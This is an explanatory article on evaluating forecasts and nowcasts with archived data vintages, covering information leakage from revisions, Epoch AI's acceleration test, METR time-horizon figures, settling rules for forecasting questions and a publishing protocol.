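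*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contained the later figure. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls a forecaster perfectly calibrated if its coverage matches the stated level for every interval. In a flu example from Bracher and colleagues, the 80% intervals of two models covered 88% and 100% of outcomes, so both models' intervals were too wide.

Measuring coverage takes many tests, and a year of monthly ones is too few to distinguish intervals with 80% coverage from intervals with 60% coverage. Suppose 8 of 12 monthly intervals contain the later count. With 80% coverage, 8 or fewer would contain it about 21% of the time. With 60% coverage, 8 or more would contain it about 44% of the time.

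Time horizons grow so fast that the newest test would dominate an average of raw scores. Bracher and colleagues defend this weighting for deaths, since an error of 200 deaths matters more than an error of two. Errors in time horizons are mostly multiplicative, so it makes more sense to take logarithms of the outcome, the median and the interval ends before scoring.

AI incident counts allow one very small real-time test. When Stanford's AI Index first reported 123 incidents for 2023, the only guide to completeness was the 2022 count, which had been about 98% complete by the following June. Scaling 123 up to match gives a nowcast of 126, but the next edition reported 149. The correction cut the error only from 26 to 23, because later additions raised the 2023 count far more than they had raised the 2022 count. The scaled-up figure of 438 for 2025 can be scored in spring 2027.

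### Why the test needs old data

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. In the version of the constructed triangle where editors fell behind in April, 30 of an eventual 75 incidents were on file, and the real-time nowcast was 60. An analyst who repeats the exercise in August uses the completed triangle, in which the total for the four months grew from 102 records to 218. That gives a multiplier of 2.14 and a nowcast of 64. The error shrinks from 15 to 11 only because the analyst used April's own late reports to estimate the delays, which statisticians call *information leakage*.

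Evidence on how much leakage exaggerates a method's accuracy comes mainly from work on COVID-19. The Delphi group, a forecasting team at Carnegie Mellon University, built a database that stores every version of each value with the date of the events and the date of issue, so users can retrieve the data as they stood on any past day. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports that figures from medical insurance claims had a median error of over 10% when first issued, and typically took about 30 days to come within 5% of their final values.

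In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) used these vintages to forecast case rates one to three weeks ahead in 306 US hospital regions. One model used only past case rates, and five others each added a faster indicator, such as insurance claims or Google searches for loss of smell. Training and running the models on final data made their scores look up to 10% better. That is large compared with their real gains over a baseline that carried the latest figure forward, which on vintages were about 20% at best and about 10% at the longest horizons.

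Final data also changed which model looked best. Two of the indicators tracked doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms, using claims from different companies. They did about equally well on final data, but one clearly did better on vintages. The other's early values changed more, and it added almost no predictive value beyond past case rates. A forecaster choosing between them on final data might have picked the wrong one.

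A more recent case involves an AI system. In 2026, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that software written by their system had beaten the combined COVID-19 forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for the 2024/25 season, with an average weighted interval score 11% lower. The CDC's forecasters had worked from the data available each week, while Google's model had the corrected data. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the last data point later changed:

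| Later change in the last data point | Share of forecasts | Google's score divided by the CDC's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Google's advantage disappeared where the data had barely changed. Nine of the 1,430 cases, those with the largest revisions, produced 20% of the total gain. The flaw was in the test, and the system may still be good. Bracher and Funk note that a reworked version forecast live in the 2025/26 season and topped the rankings for all three diseases it covered.

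Tests of fast indicators must account for release dates as well as revisions. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* points out that an indicator that runs two weeks ahead of its target but takes a week to appear gives only one week of warning. Ramp's spending index comes out weeks after the month it covers, so that delay must also be subtracted from any lead it has.

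### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) comes closest to this kind of test for AI capabilities. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well the curves predicted later results. One curve is a straight line, meaning steady progress. Another has one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. A third allows a single bend. The other five curve upwards, and the most extreme reaches infinity on a finite date.

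The test uses an *expanding window*. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, predicted the later observations, then added one more observation and repeated. The main score is the average error over the six months after the cutoff.

| Measure | First cutoff | Strong evidence of acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Yes |
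| Index built from several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Yes |
| Index built from WeirdML, a coding test with five attempts and no tools | January 2025 | No |

On the three measures that sped up, the separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't commit to a precise growth rate. The WeirdML result is weak evidence of steady progress because that index has only about a year of data before reasoning models.

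Epoch AI judged the curves on later data, which penalises those that merely fit the past closely. It also prepared four versions of the data. One keeps only models that set a record, so it doesn't matter if weak models are missing. Another fills in daily values between records, so a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress. Epoch AI then dropped single models, or blocks of 10% of the data, to see whether the best curve changed. The broad conclusions held in all four versions.

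The design doesn't account for revisions. Epoch AI used METR's Time Horizon 1.1 figures and its own benchmark archive as they stood, and doesn't describe using past vintages. The window ending in January 2024 therefore uses horizons for GPT-4 that METR published two years later, and METR had published no horizons before March 2025. The mathematics index has a similar problem. Its scores depend on question difficulty, which Epoch AI appears to have estimated once from all the models together, so later models influence the scores of earlier ones. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before any existed.

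None of this matters much for judging whether progress sped up, since the best current values are the right ones for describing the past. But the errors in the test are probably smaller than a real forecaster's would have been, and that matters when choosing which curve to trust for forecasting.

METR's figures from before and after the January 2026 revision allow a rough check that the revision didn't create the acceleration. The doubling time for models since 2024 was 34% shorter than for models since 2023 in the old figures, and 32% shorter in the new ones. A full real-time test would rerun the eight curves on METR's old file, which is still public.

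### Which figure settles a question

A forecasting question needs to specify which vintage of the data gives the answer. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) notes that US employment for January can have one value in February, another in March and a third after the annual revision. The paper proposes that forecasters name the vintage they are predicting and not assume that any value is final.

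METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a revision to AI data can change the answer to a forecasting question. METR published a horizon of about 14.5 hours on 20 February 2026, then corrected it to just under 12 hours on 3 March. If a forecasting site had asked whether METR would publish a horizon above 13 hours by the end of February, the answer would be yes using the first figure and no using the corrected one, even though both came from the same test runs.

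| Settling rule | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| First published figure | Quick, and nobody can reopen it | Makes publication errors part of the answer |
| Figure at a fixed age, such as 90 days | Includes routine late reports and corrections | Someone has to save the vintage |
| Whatever the source shows on a fixed date | Easy to check | Mixes old, settled figures with new ones |
| Latest figure, whenever someone looks | Uses the best information | Never settles |

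The rule also determines what forecasters should predict. If first figures settle a question, a forecaster who thinks METR's method overstates horizons should still predict the overstated number. MacArthur and colleagues saw a similar incentive in their virus study. When part of the outcome has already been reported, a team can gain by predicting close to the partial count instead of giving its honest estimate of the whole. MacArthur and colleagues chose to score against data extracted 90 days after each nowcast, because past records showed that nearly all sequences had arrived by then.

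If a question settles on a mature figure, the forecaster has to predict the revision too. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for turning a provisional figure and its revision history into a range for the finalised one. The method needs a long record of revisions, so it suits incident counts better than METR's horizons.

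In January, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December 2026, with a median of 24 hours. A model counts only if METR has measured it in time, but the forecast's wording doesn't cover a change of tasks. On November's harder tasks, Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models.

If the forecasts are scored on the new tasks and nothing changes in the last weeks of the year, the January median was close, and Cotra's March guess of over 100 hours, which looked better informed, was nearly four times too high. If only the old tasks count, nobody can score either forecast, because METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with them. The 27 hours measured on the new, harder tasks could also correspond to a longer horizon on the old ones. A better-worded question would name the task set and say what happens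 if METR replaces it, for example by using models measured on both sets to convert between them.

### Which correction matters

Corrections take time, and some barely change the forecast. A forecaster can compare them by calculating how much each one changes the forecast for the target date. The table compares two errors in a time-horizon forecast. One is using the old doubling time of 165 days instead of 131. The other is ignoring the six weeks since the last measured model came out, which makes the starting level too low by a factor of 2^(42/131).

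| Forecast for | Effect of the wrong doubling time | Effect of ignoring the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month ahead | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| 6 months ahead | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 1 year ahead | 1.49 | 1.25 |
| 3 years ahead | 3.30 | 1.25 |

The lag matters more for the first seven months, and the doubling time matters more after that. With a lag of L days and two candidate doubling times, the effects are equal after

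L × longer / (longer − shorter)

days, which is 42 × 165 / 34, or 204 days. If horizons double every 109 days, the lag is worth about 1.3 instead of 1.25.

Whether an error in the level or in the growth rate matters more depends on the size of each. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times moved by less than 10%. A 10% error in a 131-day doubling time would take nearly four years to change a forecast by a factor of 2.3, so on those numbers the level error matters more for a three-year question. But METR's change of tasks moved the doubling time by 21%, so growth rates are not always the safer input.

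Correcting for lag can also be a mistake when the question is about published figures. In a constructed example, METR takes six weeks to measure each model, the last measured model came out six weeks ago with a horizon of 8 hours, and horizons double every 131 days. The question is whether the longest *published* horizon will exceed 10 hours in 30 days. By then METR will have measured models released up to 30 days after the last one, so the expected figure is 8 × 2^(30/131), or 9.4 hours. The best model available on that date should have a horizon of 11.7 hours, but METR won't have measured it yet.

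If the 95% range runs from half to twice the estimate, the chance of passing 10 hours is about 43% using 9.4 hours and 67% using 11.7 hours. The question is about METR's page, so 43% is the right answer, and a forecaster who corrected for the lag would wrongly give 67%. If the question asked about the best available model, 67% would be right.

### A protocol for publishing

1. Save the source file on a fixed day each week, with the date in its name, and never overwrite an old copy.
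2. State the data date, meaning the date of the vintage behind the estimate. The date of the article or forecast is not enough.
3. Publish the raw figure next to the corrected one, with intervals and a line on the method.
4. Before publishing, name the vintage and the inclusion rule that will settle the estimate.
5. Log each change in the source's rules, methods or search effort, with the date it took effect.

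A published entry can be short. This one is constructed:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | AI incidents in April, by event date |
| Data date | 30 April |
| Raw count | 30 |
| Nowcast | 60 (80% interval 45 to 78) |
| Method | Chain ladder, delays of up to three months |
| Settles on | The count for April in the 31 October file, under April's inclusion rule |
| Known changes | None |

In October, the forecaster scores the raw count and the nowcast and adds both errors to the record. The spread of those errors then sets the width of later intervals.

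### Objections

An AI forecaster needs perhaps five files, which a scheduled script can save. This takes far less effort than Delphi's database, which holds more than 170 signals and took a large team to build. Saving the files can't wait, because many sources keep no convenient record of their own revisions, as Reinhart and colleagues found. The modelling can come later, and only for questions where the comparison above shows that it would change the answer.

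A more serious problem is having too little data to test a nowcast. Weekly copies saved for a year give about 50 vintages, but neighbouring vintages share most of their records, so they provide far fewer than 50 separate tests. METR's horizons have only three task sets and one correction to the fitting, which is too little to test any method of predicting revisions. Any adjustment for future revisions to the horizons is therefore best presented as an assumption, with a wider interval. For incident and model counts, forecasters can pool tests across several series and prefer methods with few parameters to estimate. Too little data is also a reason to distrust the raw figure, because its errors are just as poorly known.

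The raw count of 30 is more misleading than the nowcast of 60, because using it as April's total assumes that April's data are complete. But the nowcast can look more exact than it is, since people may quote it without its interval and readers may take it for a count. Publishing both figures shows the size of the correction.

The objection is right when the delay estimate comes from the wrong records. In the constructed example of prominent and obscure models, the database held 27 of a month's 30 prominent models. Dividing 27 by 45%, the completeness of the whole database, would give 60, which is 30 too high, while the raw count was only 3 too low. A real-time test on prominent models alone would have shown this error, and the forecaster should then publish the raw count as the best estimate.
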